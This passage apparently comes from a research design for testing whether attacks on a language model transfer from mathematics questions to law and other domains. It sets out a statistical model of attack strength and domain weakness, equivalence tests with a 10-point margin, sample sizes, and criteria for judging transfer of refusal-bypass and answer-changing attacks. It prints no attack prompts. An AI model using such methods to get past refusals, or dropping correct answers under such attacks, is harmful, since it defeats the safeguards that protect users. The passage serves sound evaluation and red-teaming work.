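where $p$ is the chance of success and $\mu$ is the general level. $A_a$ describes the attack's overall strength, $D_d$ the domain's overall weakness and $u_q$ the question's own difficulty. The term $I_{ad}$ is the most important for transfer. It measures how much better or worse an attack does in a domain than its general strength and the domain's general weakness would predict. If every $I_{ad}$ is close to zero, the attacks have nearly the same order in every domain.

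*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends models of this general type for AI benchmarks, partly because the models estimate each question's difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes how such a model can account for groups of related questions.

### Results for and against transfer

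Researchers should decide before the experiment how large a difference in success rates would matter. If they choose 10 percentage points, they need to show that the difference is smaller than that in either direction to support transfer. Finding no significant difference is not enough, since a small experiment would often miss a large gap. If an attack's true success rate is 50% in both domains, they need about 430 questions per domain for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is under 10 points.

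The best evidence that refusal bypass transfers would be that, after subtracting the controls, most attacks have success rates in all four other domains within 10 percentage points of their mathematics rates. The attacks should also keep roughly the same order by success rate, and those that worked on mathematics should work elsewhere more often than those that failed on it. If the order holds but every attack's rate shifts by a similar amount, mathematics would still be useful for choosing attacks, but forecasting a rate would require some measurements in the new domain.

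Transfer would look doubtful if many attacks' success rates differed between domains by clearly more than 10 points, in different directions, and the attacks changed places in the ranking. Checking settled law and hard cases separately would help to explain why. If the mathematics rates don't predict the rates for settled law, which has an answer key, the lack of a key can't be the reason. If they predict the rates for settled law but not for hard cases, the missing key or some other feature of hard cases, such as their length, is a more likely explanation than the subject.

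Rates near 0% or 100% in every domain would not show whether an attack's success in one domain predicts its success in another. Researchers should therefore choose at least some attacks that succeed on about 20% to 80% of mathematics questions, then test them in the other domains without further adjustment.

The refusal-bypass and answer-changing arms need separate conclusions, because refusal bypass might transfer almost perfectly while answer-changing attacks do not. The results would also apply only to the model tested. Models respond so differently to the same objections that researchers would have to repeat the experiment on at least several models from different developers before generalising.
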